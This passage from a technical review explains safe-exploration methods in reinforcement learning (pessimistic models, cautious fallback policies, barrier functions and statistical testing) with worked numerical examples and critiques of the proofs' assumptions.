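where H is the number of steps in an episode, C is the largest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 2, H = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.01, keeping the tightening down to 0.1 requires ζ to be about 0.00000007. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be very large, and say that far fewer gave safe policies in practice. A run with fewer samples may well be safe, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

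To make the agent explore, Vignola and colleagues require each policy to pass through states where the model is uncertain enough. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already does so. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring. The final policy's expected reward is then within ε of that of the best policy the agent could reach through a series of small, safe changes. The number of episodes this takes is at most proportional to γ³/ε², where γ here measures how much information the data can provide about the dynamics. Halving ε therefore raises the limit at least fourfold.

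In simulated tests with Gaussian processes, the agent had to swing up a pendulum in one task and a pole on a cart in the other. It met the safety limit in every round of learning, while a version that required safety only under the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a learned model to decide when an existing cautious policy should take over. Their method, SOOPER, gives each episode a cost budget. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

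For example, suppose the budget is 5 and the episode has already accumulated a cost of 3. The agent may take an action with a predicted remaining cost of 1.5. If the prediction is 2.5, the cautious policy acts instead. Unlike Recovery RL, this method needs a fallback policy that is safe before exploration starts, such as one trained in a simulator or on recorded data.

The prediction is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every step. The theorem's penalty can be very large. For example, suppose γ = 0.99, the state has two variables, the noise is 0.01, the confidence factor is 2 and the maximum cost per step is 1. An uncertainty of 0.0001 in the next state then adds about 4.8 to the predicted cost of each step. Until the model is extremely accurate, the cautious policy would be in control most of the time.

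The task policy trains on simulated episodes in the learned model. When the cautious policy would take over, the episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. This reduces the task policy's incentive to rely on the cautious policy. For example, if the estimate is 2 and a different safe route would earn 6, the task policy learns to take the other route.

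Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model's error estimates are correct and that the cautious policy is at least as safe, from every state, as the best policy for the task. The second condition is hard to meet when the cautious policy is trained on a simulator that doesn't match the real system.

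### Where neural networks replace the proofs' models

Both methods work on a real remote-controlled race car, but there they use ensembles of neural networks, which the proofs don't cover. The car makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. Its sensors and motors respond with a delay.

Vignola and colleagues' agent first learned from recordings of real driving and then continued learning on the car, with three random seeds. It improved on its starting policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. The limit applied to a cost, defined as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so any limit above zero permits a light collision. A version that averaged the networks' cost predictions, instead of requiring every network to predict a safe result, had higher costs during training.

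Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER with five seeds, starting from a cautious policy trained in a simulator. The agent roughly doubled its reward and met the safety constraint throughout. In simulation, SOOPER also met the constraints in five tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, and in one task with camera images.

These results show that requiring agreement between several networks helps in practice. But the first proof requires one sample to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, and the second requires the true dynamics to lie within the estimated error range. An ensemble is not guaranteed to meet either condition, because all its networks can make the same mistake.

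### How far can safe exploration get?

An uncertain model allows only a small safe set, and the agent can collect data to improve the model only inside that set. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study where the process of improving the model and expanding the set ends.

The algorithm requires deterministic dynamics and a finite grid of states. For every state and action, the model lists all the next states that might follow. The algorithm finds the largest set of state-action pairs that is safe for every possibility on these lists, then explores that set completely. It next uses a limit L on how quickly the dynamics can change to rule out next states elsewhere, and repeats until neither the set nor the model changes.

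Suppose we have measured that full braking slows the car from 3 to 2.6 m/s in one step, and we want to predict its speed after one step of full braking from 3.2 m/s. If we consider only speed, L = 1 means that the new speed will be between 2.4 and 2.8 m/s. With L = 2, it could be as high as 3 m/s, so we have to allow that the brakes might be only half as strong as they were at 3 m/s. An overestimate of L is still safe, but it can keep the car from ever driving faster.

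In the first test, the state is a position and a speed, and the action changes the speed. The table shows how much of the true maximal set the agent found.

| Assumed L | Rounds | Share of the maximal set found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by about 10 per cent only slowed exploration, but overestimating it by about 16 per cent stopped exploration almost immediately. The agent's initial knowledge mattered just as much. With L at its true value, the agent found the whole set if it started with the exact dynamics within two grid units of the resting point. When it started with the dynamics within only one unit, and for no more actions than before, it found only 0.44 per cent. On a pendulum, it stopped at about 52 per cent.

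These problems are tiny, and the thresholds will differ in other problems. The first has 1,271 states and five actions, and the running time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Still, the examples show that an agent can follow a correct safety proof and learn almost nothing. A designer who doesn't know L can start with a high value and lower it, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but the guarantee no longer holds if the chosen value falls below the true one.

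### Bounding the probability of failure

A *barrier function* can bound the probability of failure even when every action carries some risk and no set of states keeps the agent safe with certainty. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) learns such a function from data. Unlike the control barrier functions discussed earlier, it is low in safe states and high in failure states.

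Suppose the function is never negative, is at most η at the start and is at least ν in every failure state. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, then

probability of failure within T steps ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

With η = 0.02, c = 0.0005, T = 200 and ν = 1, the limit is 12 per cent. Finding c is hard because c depends on what happens next. The method, called KBSE, predicts the function's next value from what followed similar recorded states and actions, then adds an allowance for prediction error.

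This allowance shrinks slowly as the number of samples N grows. For the kernel that KBSE uses, it is about 3.45/√N at 95 per cent confidence, or 0.0034 for a million samples. Because the allowance is part of c, it accumulates at every step, and over 200 steps it alone adds about 0.69 to the upper bound on the failure probability. Reducing that 0.69 to 0.1 would take almost 50 million samples.

Majumdar and colleagues tested KBSE on seven simulated tasks and report that the learned policies are safe with a probability of at least 0.572 to 0.972, depending on the task. Their theorem requires that in every state some action keeps the expected rise within c, so c must be large enough for the worst state. But the printed formula for c takes the smallest value over all states, which is only guaranteed to be large enough for the best one. If the calculations used the formula as printed, the reported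 probabilities don't follow from the theorem.

The bound also applies to the learned policy, not to training, during which the agent fails many times. Violations ranged from 24 for a pole on a cart to 105,113 for a four-legged robot. This may be partly because KBSE fits its function to labels of the current state, so a car 1 m from the wall at 4 m/s counts as safe. The filter changes an action only if the predicted next state scores as high as a failure, and by then it is often too late to brake.

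In final tests on the larger tasks, KBSE's policies for the hopping robot, two-legged walker, four-legged robot and humanoid had no safety cost and earned more reward than those of the four comparison methods. Its failures during training make it more suitable for a simulator than for exploration on a real robot.

### What a clean test shows

A designer can also treat the learned function as a black box. Suppose a network estimates the car's safety margin. The designer picks random states that the network rates as safe, places a simulated car in each one, runs the recovery policy and counts the crashes.

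If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If each trial independently fails with a small probability p, the chance of N trials without a failure is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5 per cent when pN = ln 20, or about 3. After N trials without a failure, the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. Showing that it is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If each takes ten seconds on a real car, that is 83 hours of driving, and a car that fails once in a thousand trials would crash about 30 times during the test.

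If some trials fail, *scenario optimisation* can correct the filter by raising its threshold to the highest score of any state that led to a crash. For example, a network that overestimates the margin by 10 cm at 4 m/s might give crashing states scores of up to 0.09 m. Raising the threshold to 0.09 m after 30,000 trials would give the designer 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 random states both passes the filter and leads to a crash. If only half the tested states pass the new threshold, the failure rate among those could be as high as 1 in 5,000.

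A single unusual error can push the threshold so high that hardly any states pass. The designer can ignore a few of the highest-scoring crashes, but this weakens the bound. Ignoring five, for example, raises the bound from about 3/N to 10.5/N.

*Conformal prediction* can set the same threshold, but the guarantee takes a different form. With 999 trials and no crashes ignored, the chance that one new random state passes the filter and crashes is at most 1 in 1,000, averaged over all the sets of trials the designer might have drawn. The bound from scenario optimisation applies to the particular set the designer drew, so it is weaker, at about 3 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Lin and Bansal have applied both techniques to safe sets represented by neural networks.

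Neither technique requires the network to be accurate or the state space to be small, but the result holds only for the distribution of states in the test. Suppose the network is wrong in 0.01 per cent of states, all of them fast approaches to the wall. A test on evenly spread states would probably find at most two such errors in 15,000 trials. But if the task policy learns to approach fast and spends 5 per cent of its time in those states, errors will occur 500 times as often as in the test.

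The bound also no longer applies once the tested policy changes, which is a serious problem for an agent still learning. Testing every new version of a task policy with 30,000 trials would take far more experience than training it. Testing a fixed recovery policy instead avoids this repetition, but the states it has to handle still change as the task policy learns.

Yun and colleagues' results show that two methods can both complete one task without violations and still differ in safety on another. PS2-RL completed 10,000 unicycle episodes without a violation, which by the formula above puts an upper limit of about 0.03 per cent on the average failure rate of its ten trained policies. The method with a large penalty has no safety proof, but it also had no violations, so the same limit applies. On the quadrotor, that method failed in about one episode in a thousand, while PS2-RL again had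 no violations.
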